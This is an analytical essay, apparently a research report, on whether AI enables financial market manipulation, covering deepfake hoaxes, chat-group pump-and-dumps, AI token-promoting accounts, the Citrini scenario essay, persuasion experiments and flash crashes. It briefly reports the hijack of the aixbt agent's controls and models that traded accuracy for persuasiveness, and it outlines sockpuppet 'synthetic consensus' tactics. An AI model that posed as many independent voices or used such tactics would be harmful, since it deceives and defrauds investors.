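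Some of the dip may have been chance. Typical moves grow with the square root of time, so an index that usually moves 1% in a day usually moves about 0.1% in four minutes. The fall that morning was two or three times that size. Given the timing, the picture probably had some effect, but dips this small often happen without a hoax.

A skilled person with photo-editing software could have made the 2023 picture, though more slowly, and a false report can move markets without a picture. In 2013, a one-sentence tweet from the Associated Press's hijacked account falsely reported explosions at the White House and knocked about 0.9% off the S&P 500, at least three times the fall in 2023. Readers trusted the Associated Press, and the apparent source seems to have mattered more than whether there was a picture.

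### Faked experts and share-tipping chat groups

Fraudsters also use AI to impersonate people investors trust. In April 2024 India's National Stock Exchange warned investors about faked videos in which its chief executive, Ashishkumar Chauhan, appeared to recommend shares. In 2025 fraudsters ran social media advertisements with faked videos of Martin Wolf, the chief economics commentator of the *Financial Times*, inviting people to join WhatsApp groups for investment tips.

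Once people have joined, some organisers of such groups direct members to a fake trading website and steal their deposits, which has no effect on any share price. Others run a pump-and-dump in a thinly traded listed share, with the members as the buyers. Warnings about AI investment scams often group the two together, so a rising number of faked videos is weak evidence of rising market manipulation. For example, The Regulatory Review cites a 1,000% increase in deepfake misconduct between 2022 and 2023, but that figure isn't a count of attempts to move a price.

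The chat-group method can cause large price moves without AI. In March 2025 American prosecutors charged seven people over a scheme involving China Liberal Education, a small company listed on Nasdaq. They alleged that promoters used stolen names and photographs to pose as American investment advisers in online messages, persuaded people to buy the shares, and made about $214 million before the price collapsed. A language model could let a smaller crew hold many more such conversations, in better English, and a faked video could bring in more victims. But prosecutors have little reason to establish which messages a model wrote, because the deception is the same either way.

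### AI accounts that promoted crypto tokens

In 2024, Andy Ayrey, an artist and AI researcher in New Zealand, launched an X account called Truth Terminal. He had trained a language model partly on conversations between chatbots, and it wrote the account's posts, many of them about an absurd internet religion. In October, an anonymous person created a crypto token named after that religion, Goatseus Maximus (GOAT), and told the account about it. Truth Terminal then began promoting the token. The total value of the tokens reached hundreds of millions of dollars within two weeks and briefly passed $1 billion in November, but later fell by more than 90%.

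GOAT's price move is the largest in which AI-written posts played a central part, but it fits the definition of manipulation poorly. GOAT had no earnings or products to lie about, and buyers knew that an AI account was promoting it. People had openly sent the account tokens, and these holdings, which a dishonest stock tipster would hide, were part of the joke. Buyers could still have overestimated the account's independence, since Ayrey supervised its posts.

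GOAT is also the only case in which a person could not easily have done the same. Celebrities have long moved token prices with a post, but buyers were interested in GOAT because a machine seemed to be promoting a cause of its own. The case is therefore a poor guide to how AI can help with ordinary manipulation, where the author usually has to pass for a human expert. The novelty should also fade as such accounts become common.

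Another account, aixbt, works more like an analyst. It launched in late 2024, reads posts by hundreds of crypto commentators and publishes its own remarks about which tokens are attracting attention. It also has its own token, whose total value exceeded $500 million in January 2025. Any effect on the tokens it mentions is hard to measure, because a token that rises after an aixbt post may already have been rising in response to the human posts that the program had read.

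Followers of such an account are also at risk if someone else takes control of it. In March 2025 an intruder got into aixbt's control panel and made it send out about $100,000 worth of cryptocurrency. Someone with the same access could have published a recommendation instead. That would be much like the hijacking of the SEC's account in 2024, except that the target would be a new kind of account.

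### The schemes that nobody has found

A person could have done the same work in almost all of these cases, and AI has not been shown to have produced a large trading profit from a false story in any of them. But the public record mostly contains people who were easy to catch, such as Woolcott, who met his target in person, and Sun, who posted 17 near-copies from one account. We therefore can't conclude from these cases that AI is of little use to manipulators.

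A record of only the schemes that were caught can be misleading. Suppose, for illustration, that there are 100 schemes, half careless and half skilled, and that investigators catch 20% of the careless ones and 2% of the skilled ones. They would catch ten careless schemes and one skilled one. Someone judging only from these cases would think that about 90% of schemes were careless, when half were.

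The record is also out of date. Sun's penalty came 32 months after his articles, and Woolcott's sentence came 20 months after the FCA opened its investigation. The court cases of 2026 therefore mostly involve models from 2023 and 2024, which were far weaker than today's. If investigations keep taking this long, most schemes that use current models will come to light in 2028 or later.

The known cases are also skewed towards China, because it punishes people for spreading false market stories even when they earn almost nothing, which makes cases like Ban's public. Elsewhere, a regulator would probably never notice an author who made $24 from an AI-written rumour.

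AI use often becomes known only because someone mentions it. Woolcott described it to investigators, and Ban raised it as a defence. If a manipulator doesn't mention it, the records may show only ordinary fraud, so some of the pump-and-dump cases that courts have already decided could have involved AI.

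## Can an essay with no false facts move a market?

It probably can. On February 23, 2026, US shares fell the day after an essay about an imaginary economic crisis in 2028 went viral. The essay broke no news, and its authors labelled it a scenario. But investors had other reasons to sell that Monday, so it's hard to tell how much of the fall the essay caused.

### The Citrini essay

James van Geelen founded the investment research firm Citrini Research in 2023, and its newsletter became the top one in finance on the publishing platform Substack, according to *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay* (Lichtenberg, 2026). On Sunday, February 22, Citrini (2026) published "The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis", based on an idea from its co-author, the investor Alap Shah. The essay is written as a memo to investors dated June 30, 2028. In its scenario, US unemployment has reached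 10.2%, and the S&P 500 has fallen 38% from a peak in October 2026.

In the story, companies replace office workers with AI and spend the savings on better AI, which lets them lay off more people. Those people spend less, so other companies cut costs in the same way. Software companies default on their loans, and well-paid households start to struggle to pay their mortgages. AI agents also shop around for the lowest price, which ruins businesses that depend on fees or customers' habits. The delivery company DoorDash is the main example. Mastercard, American Express and the investment firm KKR also suffer.

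The memo includes invented headlines credited to Bloomberg, Reuters and the *Financial Times*. They would be forgeries if they had current dates, but they are dated October 2026 or later. The memo describes itself in the preface as "a scenario, not a prediction", and ends by reminding readers that it is still February 2026 and that the downward spiral has not begun. Someone who saw only a screenshot of a headline would miss both disclaimers.

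In *The 2035 Global Intelligence Crisis*, Linas puts the essay's readership on X at 16 million and notes that Michael Burry, an investor famous for betting against American mortgages before 2008, shared it. In *Technology is rain*, Gouws (2026) says that views had reached the tens of millions before the stock market opened on Monday, and that worried professionals were sharing it on WhatsApp. The number of people who read the essay may be lower, since it is long and not everyone who views a post reads it.

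### What fell on Monday

The Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large companies, lost 822 points, or 1.7%, according to City AM's *Citrini Research report rattles markets as AI fears deepen tech sell-off*. The table also gives Linas's figures for DoorDash and KKR, and Gouws's for a large fund of software shares.

| | Fall on February 23 | Link to the essay | Other reasons to fall |
|---|---|---|---|
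| IBM | 13.2% | General theme of AI replacing software | Anthropic's COBOL announcement |
| KKR | 9% | Its shares fall after loan defaults | Existing worries about loans to software companies |
| DoorDash | 6.6% | Main example of a ruined business | General fear of AI |
| Software fund | 5% | Software is the first sector to suffer | A sell-off that was already weeks old |
| S&P 500 | 1% | Falls 38% from its peak | All of these, plus tariffs and Iran |

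A 1% fall doesn't require many investors to believe the story. In the essay, the S&P 500 peaks at about 8,000 and drops to about 5,000. The real index stood just under 7,000, so a drop to 5,000 would have been a fall of nearly 30%. If investors price shares by averaging over possible futures, they only had to raise their estimate of the chance of that crash by three or four percentage points to lower the index by 1%. Van Geelen put the odds at 10% to 15%, according to Spoken Goods' *James van Geelen on his viral AI doom scenario*, an interview summary. A reader who had never considered the scenario and accepted his odds would value the index 3% to 4% lower.

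### The authors' account and the rebuttals

Van Geelen told Bloomberg that he would have kept the essay behind a paywall if he had known shares would react. He thinks the essay set off investors who were already anxious about AI, according to Oninvest's *What we know about the 33-year-old author of the Citrini report*. He admitted that his firm's model portfolio was not built for a financial crisis. In June, Citrini (2026) was still "medium-term bullish" on American shares in *Macro Memo*. Shah, chief investment officer of Lotus Technology Management, used the attention to call for a tax on gains from AI to cushion job losses, according to Bloomberg's *Citrini Report Author Maps Out Playbook for Dealing With AI* (2026).

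Economists mostly thought the story made no sense. *2026 Global Intelligence Crisis* (2026), by Citadel Securities, one of the largest trading firms, argues that it breaks the rules of national accounting. A country's output always equals the sum of consumption, investment, government spending and net exports, so output can't keep rising while total spending collapses. Profits from AI would still flow into some part of that spending, even if their owners spend less of each dollar than workers do. The paper adds that new technology usually spreads slowly, and that rapid automation would raise the price of computing power until human workers became cheaper for some tasks.

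In *When Extraterrestrials Attacked the Stock Market*, Krugman could think of no case in which technology caused an economic crisis by wiping out an industry. He argues that this could happen only if the losers were so deep in debt that they cut their spending by more than the winners increased theirs, and he sees no evidence of that. The essay he disputes describes such a mechanism, through mortgages and software loans, so the disagreement is about how fragile those debts are.

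The accounting argument is also consistent with a milder version of the story, in which output and profits grow while wages stagnate. Lichtenberg writes that the investor Paul Kedrosky raised this possibility, known as an Engels' pause. The term refers to a long period in the Industrial Revolution when British workers gained little from growth.

Citadel Securities also cited current data showing that job advertisements for software engineers were up 11% on the year and that daily use of AI at work was steady. These figures weaken the case for an imminent crisis, but they can't disprove a story that begins later. Investors who read both documents on Tuesday still had to judge how likely the crisis was.

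### Did the essay cause the fall?

Many accounts treat the essay as the cause. Linas writes that it "moved the Dow 821 points", and CHRO Association's *The blog post that rattled Wall Street* says Bloomberg and the *Wall Street Journal* cited it as a proximate cause. Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) more cautiously calls the dip perhaps the first "partly caused by a self-published work of fiction". Journalists have to explain each day's market by the evening, and a viral essay is an appealing explanation even if it didn't cause the move.

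Fear of AI was already driving prices. Frank Flight, who wrote Citadel Securities' rebuttal, had said so in *Infl-AI-tion Risks* (2026), five days before the essay appeared. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *People are getting fake news on their phones* that software companies had lost about $2 trillion in value in the preceding weeks as Anthropic's Claude gained new abilities.

That Monday, Anthropic announced a tool for working with COBOL, an old programming language that many banks still use. IBM sells the large computers that run much of this code, and its shares had their worst day since 2000. IBM is one of the 30 companies in the Dow, so its fall accounted for some of the 822 points.

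Tariffs are a weaker explanation. The Supreme Court had just struck down many of President Trump's tariffs, and he had responded with new ones, which added uncertainty. But Moore, Dequadros and Puckette (2026), in *CIO Weekly Bulletin*, expected average tariffs in 2026 to be lower as a result, which should help many companies. DoorDash and the payment companies also import little. Moore and her colleagues also expected private lenders' exposure to software to keep worrying investors, which would help explain KKR's fall. Krugman mentions another worry, that Trump might attack Iran.

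Better evidence could separate these causes, and the simplest test is timing. If IBM's shares held steady until the COBOL announcement and then dropped, the essay did little to cause the drop. Timing is less useful for explaining the rest of the market, because the essay and the tariff news were both public before index futures resumed trading on Sunday evening.

In Citi's podcast *The Revenge of Risk Parity* (2026), recorded at 9 a.m. on Monday, the bank's strategists discussed the fear that AI would disrupt software and other industries, described the reaction to the tariff ruling as modest, and said shares were "back a bit today". They did not mention the essay. Evidently not every professional was citing it as an explanation yet, though a ten-minute podcast leaves out a lot.

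An event study could estimate the effect of being named in the essay by comparing the named companies with unnamed ones that had reacted just as strongly to earlier AI news. Comparing them with the whole market would overstate the effect, because the essay named companies that seemed especially exposed to AI, and such companies would fall further than the market in any AI scare. DoorDash fell 6.6%, which was 5.6 percentage points more than the S&P 500. If those unnamed companies fell 4% that day, for example, being named would account for only 2.6 points of DoorDash's fall.

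A later recovery wouldn't settle the question, since prices can rebound from any kind of scare. By April there was also a war around the Strait of Hormuz, which makes later prices even harder to interpret.

Researchers could also survey the people who sold. Within days of the October 1987 crash, the economist Robert Shiller sent questionnaires to thousands of investors. Respondents rated the fall in prices itself as more important than any news story. A similar survey in February 2026 could have asked sellers whether they read the essay before or after selling.

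On the evidence available, the essay probably lowered the share prices of some companies it named, most plausibly DoorDash's, and probably had little effect on IBM's. It could have caused anywhere from almost none to most of the index's 1% fall. If Robert Armstrong of the *Financial Times* was right that the market was "looking for an excuse to fall", something else would have set off a fall without the essay, so the essay may have affected when shares fell more than how far.

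### The claim that AI wrote part of it

Copyleaks' *AI-Assisted Essays are Shaking Markets* (2026) reports that 25.8% of the essay's text "may be AI-generated" and concludes that anyone can now move markets. Copyleaks sells software for detecting AI-written text, and it published the figure without describing its method or giving an error rate.

The score means little without the software's error rate. If the software wrongly flags a quarter of the passages in human-written essays of this kind, an essay with no AI text would score about 25%. If it wrongly flags only 1%, the same score would be strong evidence of AI use, but it still would not show whether a model had supplied the ideas or tidied the grammar.

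Whether a writer used AI is also not evidence of whether the text is honest. Fortune, for example, disclosed that its journalists had used generative AI as a research tool for Lichtenberg's article on the rebuttal. And even if a model wrote a quarter of the essay, other people using a model might not have had the same effect, because Citrini had a large audience and a record of successful investment ideas, which a language model can't supply.

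### How many voices become a common view

The Citrini essay was a single signed work that people chose to pass on. A narrative campaign tries to create the same effect artificially by coordinating many apparently separate voices to spread one story. Shiller's *Narrative Economics* (2017) helps explain why this could work. He argues that popular stories drive economic decisions and spread like diseases, so he uses a model from epidemiology.

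In a simple version, each person who is excited about a story passes it to c new people a day at first, and has a daily chance r of losing interest. If s is the share of the population that hasn't yet caught the story, it keeps growing as long as

c × s > r

With a contagion rate c of 0.5 and a recovery rate r of 0.1, the story spreads until only 20% of people have not caught it, and then fades. Whether the story is true matters only if it changes how readily people repeat or drop it. Automated accounts could raise c and keep a story in circulation after people would have dropped it. Shiller also warns that cause and effect are hard to separate, because stories can cause events and events can create stories. If a market falls while an essay is going viral, it is hard to tell whether one caused the other.

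Campaigns also exploit readers' trust in a crowd, whose credibility depends on its members being independent. Suppose a claim about a company is as likely to be true as false, and commentators are right about such claims 60% of the time. One commentator's endorsement raises the chance that the claim is true from 50% to 60%. If ten commentators investigate separately and all endorse it, the chance rises to 98%. If one person wrote all ten endorsements, the chance is still 60%.

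Even a slight suspicion that one author wrote all ten posts should make a reader much less confident in the claim. If independent authors are each right 60% of the time, a 1% chance that the posts share an author lowers the probability that the claim is true from 98% to 74%. The drop is this large because ten posts by one author always agree, which ten independent authors rarely do.

Like the forecasts in the paid articles, a campaign built on opinions and selected facts is harder to refute than a false announcement. No company can show that AI agents won't ruin its business by 2028. Each statement in a campaign may also be accurate, while the campaign deceives readers by leaving out facts and making its authors seem more numerous than they are. Exposing the inflated numbers requires showing that the accounts are connected, which takes longer than issuing a denial.

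A gloomy story about the economy can help bring about the weakness it describes, because people spend less when their shares fall. But a single bad day has little effect. Lichtenberg cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that a 10% fall in share prices, sustained through the second quarter of 2026, would take about half a percentage point off American growth. In proportion, a 1% fall would take off about 0.05 points, and only if it lasted.

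### Are such campaigns already under way?

In *Narrative Integrity Risk*, an article for the website Lawfare, Beall, Blask and Reynolds (2026) say that AI-enabled market manipulation is "already well underway", but none of their examples shows an AI narrative campaign moving a price.

Their main example is the bank runs of March 2023, when customers withdrew more than $42 billion from Silicon Valley Bank in a day after a surge of worried posts on Twitter. The article says the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, confirmed that social media manipulation influenced depositors. But the findings it then describes show only that share prices fell more steeply at banks that people had discussed more before the runs, which one would also expect if people talk more about banks in real trouble. The article offers no evidence that the posters were coordinated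 or used AI, and Silicon Valley Bank really did have heavy losses on its bonds.

The other examples do involve AI, but they are thefts that didn't require moving a market. A Russian group ran about 770 AI-generated Facebook ads in under a month to draw people into crypto scams. Fraudsters used a faked video call to persuade an employee of the engineering firm Arup to transfer more than £20 million.

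Blask is chief executive of QuietWire, which sells systems for handling this kind of problem, and Beall is president of its Canadian arm. They could still be right that such campaigns exist, since a skilled one would be hard to spot. But the article shows only that worried talk can spread quickly and that criminals use AI.

### Why markets need critics

Share prices are useful only if people who think a company is overvalued can say so. A critic who exposes a weak business early saves later buyers from overpaying, even if the shares fall that day. Executives and existing shareholders usually have reason to promote good news, and fewer people gain from publishing bad news. Regulation that discouraged criticism would also miss most known manipulation, because the SEC cases that Aggarwal and Wu studied overwhelmingly involved pushing prices up.

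The Citrini essay was useful even to people who thought it was wrong. Aberdeen Investments' *Global Macro Research* added a scenario called "AI eats all the jobs" to its forecasts, based on Citrini's idea but with more coherent economics. Within days of the essay's publication, several economists publicly explained why they thought it was flawed.

Influence alone is a poor test for abuse. Anthropic's COBOL announcement probably hurt IBM more than the essay hurt any company, and nobody would call a product launch manipulation. Citadel Securities also published its rebuttal to change investors' minds. A rule against moving prices with words would cover the essay, the announcement and the rebuttal, along with most good financial journalism.

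Critics already suffer for being noticed. Citrini later wrote that the essay had brought it death threats, which it jokingly called "semi-credible". Van Geelen also regretted making the essay free. If authors respond to the risk of moving markets by charging for their work, paying clients will see warnings first, and ordinary investors will find out when prices fall.

Companies could also dismiss people who have found real problems by calling their criticism a narrative attack. Beall and colleagues recommend that firms watch for drift away from their "established story", but an honest critic causes the same drift. They do ask whether companies can distinguish manipulation from genuine concern. A company under criticism is badly placed to judge this because it has a stake in the answer.

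The opposite worry is that calling something an opinion can excuse almost anything. An author can hide a bet against a company, or pose as a hundred independent investors, without stating a false fact. Securities law treats opinion differently from fact but doesn't always protect it. Requiring authors to disclose their positions and removing networks of fake accounts would address both deceptions, and nobody would have to rule on whether a forecast is too gloomy. Citrini could still have published its essay under those rules, as long as readers could see who wrote it and what they stood to gain.

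## Does AI make false financial content more persuasive or only cheaper?

Present evidence suggests that AI mainly makes false financial content cheaper to produce, rather than more persuasive. Readers find a short AI-written text about as convincing as one written by a person. AI is better than people at persuading someone in conversation, largely because it can make far more claims in the same time, but the experiments that show this were about politics and charity, not shares.

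### Four things a manipulator needs

A false story needs plausible text, so that readers don't dismiss it at once. A manipulator who targets many companies or poses as many people also needs the text to vary, because readers and platforms notice copies. The story then has to reach people with money to trade, and they have to find its source credible.

Language models can produce plausible, varied text at almost no cost, but they do much less to give it an audience or credibility. Sun Zheyuan's 17 articles about soda ash had few readers, and ChatGPT's help with the documents did not make Christopher Woolcott's takeover bid believable. The hijackers of the Associated Press's account needed only one sentence because the account already had an audience and a reputation.

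Varied predictions can make some accounts look credible by chance. If 1,000 accounts each guess at random five times whether a share will rise or fall, about 31 will be right every time, and a reader who comes across one of those sees a perfect record. This trick is older than computers, but producing 1,000 plausible commentators used to require a large staff. The trick fails if readers can see that one person runs all the accounts.

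An AI adviser might also earn trust by being useful first. In one experiment in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), a record of helpful advice made AI advisers more persuasive, but not human ones. An account that gave sound tips for months could later exploit that trust, much like the opportunist in Benabou and Laroque's model. But sound tips require good information about a company, which fluent writing doesn't provide.

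### Can readers tell that AI wrote the news?

Readers usually can't tell whether a person or a machine wrote a news text. In *Can Humans Tell?*, Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026) asked 1,054 people to judge whether news texts were human or machine-written, and whether they were legitimate or fake. Across 2,318 judgments, participants could not reliably tell human writing from the output of any of six language models. One of the models had only 7 billion parameters, small enough to run on a good laptop, so a manipulator doesn't need a commercial chatbot to write passable news.

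People who said they knew the subject judged more accurately. The correlation was 0.35, so self-reported expertise accounted for about 12% of the variation in accuracy. This is another reason obscure companies make easier targets, since fewer of the people who read about them are experts. Loth and his co-authors also report that accuracy fell after about 30 texts, but participants averaged only two judgments each, so few of them can have judged that many.

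*Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026) reviews similar experiments. In one, 63 university lecturers correctly identified 57% of AI-written academic texts and 64% of human-written ones, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Other experiments found no ability to tell the difference, but two of those had only seven or eight participants, too few to detect a modest skill.

People who fail to recognise AI text may still not believe it. *Beliefs and sharing intentions of human- and AI-generated fake news* (Stefkovics and Gere, 2026) tested belief directly with 27,000 people in 27 European countries. Each person rated how real eight headlines about the war in Ukraine seemed on a four-point scale. Half the headlines were AI-written and half were false. AI-written headlines scored 2.40 and human-written ones 2.34. The gap between true and false headlines was 0.45 points, more than seven times as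 large. A difference as small as 0.06 could come from the particular headlines chosen, so a false headline seems no less believable, and at most slightly more believable, when a model writes it.

People recognize AI more easily in conversation. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, 94% of participants who had talked to an AI adviser correctly identified it as AI afterwards. Its messages were about four times as long as the human advisers' messages.

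### What makes a model persuasive

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues ran three experiments in which almost 77,000 British adults discussed political issues with one of 19 models. Participants rated their agreement with a political position on a 100-point scale before and after the conversation. The researchers measured persuasion as the difference between these participants' final opinions and those of a control group.

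The best predictor of persuasion was the number of checkable claims a model made. Models told to argue with facts and evidence shifted opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Each extra claim was associated with a further shift of about 0.3 points. Tailoring the argument to the person's views and background added only about 0.4 points, so the common fear of psychologically targeted messages looks overstated, at least for these models.

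The most persuasive models were often less accurate. One version of GPT-4o got 62% of its claims right when told to use information and 78% otherwise. But the errors themselves don't seem to have persuaded people. A model told to make facts up made slightly more false claims and was no more persuasive.

Persuasive models do not have to be large or expensive. The researchers trained a second model to predict which replies would change people's minds, and used it to choose among a small open-weight model's candidate replies. This raised the small model's persuasive effect from about 6 points to 9, matching a version of GPT-4o.

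*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared newer models with skilled people. AI shifted political opinions by about 13 points, elite competitive debaters by 8.3 and professional canvassers by 6.9. The debaters averaged 54 words per reply and took about 95 seconds to write them, while AI produced 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers limited AI to the debaters' length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had been coached with the AI's help. In these experiments, AI was more persuasive mainly because it could write more text in less time.

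Participants were also bad at noticing falsehoods. The share of false claims in a conversation barely correlated (0.05) with participants' sense that the other side had lied or made things up.

### How far this carries over to investors

In the 2025 experiments, talking to a model was 41% to 52% more persuasive than reading a 200-word message that a model had written, which implies that the message alone shifted opinions by about 7 points. Most market-moving content is one-way, like press releases and articles, so the larger effects of conversation are less relevant to it. They are most relevant to investment chat groups, where an organiser can answer each member's doubts.

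The participants were also paid to take part, and the conversations in the 2026 opinion experiments lasted a median of 14 minutes. Few investors would give a stranger that much time. People also have more reason to check a claim before risking their savings than before changing a political opinion. The 2026 study did include a test with real money, in which AI persuaded people to give 15 pence more of a £1 bonus to charity than professional canvassers did. This shows that the effect isn't limited to survey answers, but it is weak evidence of how AI would affect a $5,000 share purchase.

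Other differences favour a manipulator. Five to ten months later, AI's effect on participants' opinions had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. That would matter in an election campaign, but less in a pump-and-dump, which may need people to believe a story for only a few days. A manipulator also doesn't need to persuade the average reader. In the earlier example of a small company, the $50,000 of buying that raised the price by 2.1% could come from 50 people spending $1,000 each.

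Experiments suggest that people partly follow AI investment advice. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Follow AI Advice?*, asked 400 South Korean employees to divide a hypothetical pension among eleven products, then showed them either a cautious or an aggressive AI recommendation. About 37% of the difference between the two recommendations appeared in people's final choices. For example, if the recommendations had differed by 20 percentage points in their allocation to shares, the final portfolios would have differed by about seven points.

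Some participants also received a short rationale, but it made no detectable difference, which suggests that fluent argument isn't what moves investors. The participants may have trusted the recommendation because researchers supplied it, so its source may have mattered more than its wording. They might also have been more cautious with their own money.

Investors can struggle to judge the advice they get. *Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?* (2025), a laboratory study, found that participants did not necessarily recognize good advice, and that an AI adviser's personality could lead them to trust a worse adviser.

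AI can also protect investors who ask it for a second opinion. *Large Language Models Outperform Humans in Fraud Detection* (2026) compared advice from seven models and 1,201 people on twelve investment opportunities, some fraudulent. The models never endorsed a fraud, while the people did so 13% to 14% of the time. But an adviser can often recognise a fraudulent fund from impossible returns or the seller's regulatory status, and there are no such clues in a false report of a fire at a real company's factory.

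### AI-written articles about real shares

Real investors have already reacted to thousands of AI-written articles, most of them presumably honest. Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The AI Content Problem* describes a study in which Mark Bradshaw and colleagues ran detection software on about 76,000 Seeking Alpha articles. The share written by AI rose from 1.6% to 13.5% after ChatGPT's launch, then fell steeply after the site banned AI writing in 2023.

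The researchers compared trading in the ten minutes before and after each article appeared. Volume rose 15.6% after human-written articles and 8.0% after AI-written ones, so an author would need almost two AI articles to prompt as much trading as one human article. Authors who used AI published only 33.1% more articles than those who didn't, though a manipulator who automated the whole process could publish far more. AI articles drew a stronger reaction if their authors had been on the site for at least 18 months, which suggests that experience or reputation still mattered.

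Because articles took less effort to write, authors also covered more small companies. The share of companies with any coverage on the site rose from about 40% to 47%, and liquidity improved by 5% to 6%. A manipulator could likewise write about companies that were once not worth the effort, but honest articles that contradict the false claims might also be more common.

*AI, Opinion Ecosystems, and Finance* (Hirshleifer, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compared Seeking Alpha with WallStreetBets, a Reddit forum known for risky bets. Seeking Alpha's editors review every article, and the site bans authors from using multiple accounts. Very optimistic AI articles there preceded an average gain of 0.35% over the following week. The gain did not reverse, which suggests that the articles contained real information. Bradshaw found that readers reacted less to AI articles at first, which could mean that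 they underrated them.

WallStreetBets publishes posts without review and lets people use several accounts, so it is the kind of forum where one person could most easily imitate a crowd, though the data don't show that anyone did. AI-written posts there preceded heavier trading and larger price swings, and the odds of an extreme, lottery-like jump rose by 44% over the next week. Commenters also tended to echo the mood of AI posts. But AI use was 44% to 55% higher after periods of heavy buying by small investors, so the posts may have followed the excitement instead of causing it.

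### News that reads like a fake

Researchers have no large sample of false company news known to be AI-written, so *Market reactions to deceptive language in fake news* (Ng, Ke and colleagues, 2026), a study from Singapore Management University, examined writing style instead. It used a model trained to recognise the language of fake news to score articles about S&P 500 companies by how closely they resembled fakes written by people or by AI.

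Ng and colleagues found that articles resembling human-made fakes were associated with lower trading volume than normal and smaller abnormal returns, regardless of direction, while articles resembling AI-made fakes were associated with higher volume and larger abnormal returns. They see a risk that markets fail to recognise deception by AI. Their result would make sense if investors had learned to distrust the style of human-made fakes but not that of AI-made ones.

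An article's resemblance to fake or AI-written articles can't prove that it is false or that AI wrote it. Suppose one article in 100 is fake, and software flags 90% of the fakes and 10% of the genuine articles. Out of 1,000 articles, it would flag nine fakes and 99 genuine ones, so about 92% of the flagged articles would be genuine. If the market reacted to the flagged articles, it would mostly be reacting to real news.

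The style could also be a side effect of the event. If news agencies cover dramatic events in quick, formulaic reports that resemble AI text, the events would explain the price moves. Researchers could check this by scoring articles from before ChatGPT's launch in November 2022, when AI-written news was rare. If the same style already accompanied heavy trading then, AI-made fakes can't be the reason.

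### Would a flood of false stories work?

Some researchers think scale is the main danger. In *Industrialized Deception*, a survey of research on AI misinformation, Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026) argue that computing power has replaced human labour as the limit on disinformation campaigns. They warn of "synthetic consensus", in which coordinated AI content makes a view look widely held. In markets, one person could pose as a crowd of investors in a narrative campaign, or write a different story about each of thousands of small companies.

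This side can cite the experiments in which readers failed to spot AI text, and evidence that audiences still engage with it. *AI writing on social media is associated with greater engagement and productivity* (Wu, Ng and colleagues, 2026) scored almost a million LinkedIn posts for signs of AI writing. It compared posts by the same author, so an author's fame could not explain the results. On a scale from 0 to 1, each increase of 0.1 in the AI score went with 1.5% more reactions and comments. If that rate held across the whole scale, a fully AI-written post would get about 16% more than a fully human one. Most of the difference came from AI posts being longer and containing fewer links. But people can like a post without believing it, and few LinkedIn posts ask readers to buy shares.

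The opposing view is that attention and reputation are harder to get than text, so cheaper text changes little. The weaker reaction to AI articles on Seeking Alpha and Sun's small readership support this. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) also note that online content varies far more in how many people see it than in how persuasive it is.

A flood of text might even weaken the manipulator, as in Gelsomini's model of rumours. *Industrialized Deception* describes Emilio Ferrara's theory that people will rationally discount all digital evidence once fakes are everywhere and checking costs much more than faking. The loss of trust after the SEC exposed paid articles was a mild version of this, and Kogan and colleagues found that it was especially large for articles that seemed less authentic.

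Scepticism isn't the same as discernment, though. According to *Industrialized Deception*, people who were more suspicious of news were no better at spotting fakes.

Cheap text also leaves a manipulator's other costs unchanged. Suppose, for illustration, that each target requires a $10,000 stake, that buying and selling the stake costs $100, and that a story that works brings in $2,000. If a writer charges $200 per story, the manipulator breaks even when 15% of the stories work. If the text is free, the break-even rate falls to 5%. Below that rate, each extra story loses money on average. Targeting 1,000 companies at once would also tie up $10 million.

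On these numbers, AI turns a loss into a profit only when between 5% and 15% of stories succeed. If the number of stories grew so large that sceptical readers pushed the success rate below 5%, the stories would lose money even with AI.

Researchers could settle the dispute by measuring how much each false story moves prices as the number of stories grows. The people worried about scale are right if the effect per story barely falls, but if doubling the number of stories halves the effect of each, the manipulator gains nothing from producing more.

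Researchers could test this without publishing lies about real companies by setting up a laboratory market where people trade invented shares for real money. Some groups would see one false story, while others would see ten versions of it under different names. The researchers could also vary how much AI-written text surrounded the stories and whether participants knew about it. Comparing prices across the groups would show whether ten apparent authors move a market more than one does, and whether the effect lasts once traders expect fake authors.

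## Could false text set off a crash among automated traders?

False text could probably set off a crash in a thinly traded share, though nobody has documented a crash caused by AI agents acting on a false story. The closest precedent, a false post from a hijacked news account in 2013, lowered the S&P 500 by about 0.9% for a few minutes. A crash in 2010 was roughly ten times as deep and involved no false news. But in 2026, retail brokers began letting customers hand their trading to AI agents, and in tests a single invented report often changes what such agents do.

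### How a headline could become a crash

A flash crash is a steep fall in price that mostly reverses within minutes. A false headline could start one if programs that read news respond by selling. When many of them use similar models or rules, they sell at about the same time, and their orders arrive faster than buy orders. Market makers, the firms that normally stand ready to buy and sell, then lower their bids or withdraw them, because they can't tell whether the sellers know something they don't. With fewer buyers, each sale pushes the price down more.

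The falling price then triggers selling by people and programs that never saw the headline. Some of this comes from stop-loss orders, which sell automatically once a price drops to a set level. Suppose each 1% fall triggers enough new selling to push the price down by a further k%. The first fall then grows to

total fall = first fall / (1 − k)

If the headline alone causes a 2% fall, the total fall is 4% when k is 0.5 and 10% when k is 0.8. If k reaches 1, the fall sustains itself until new buyers arrive or trading stops. The false story only starts this process, and a large honest sale can start it too.

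### The crash of 2010 and the hijack of 2013

An honest sale set off a crash among automated traders on May 6, 2010. Shares were already falling over fears about Greek debt when an investment firm began selling 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500, worth about $4.1 billion. American regulators later found that the firm's program was set to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. High-frequency traders, whose programs hold positions for seconds, bought some of the contracts and then rapidly traded them back and forth. This raised the trading volume, so the firm's program sold faster.

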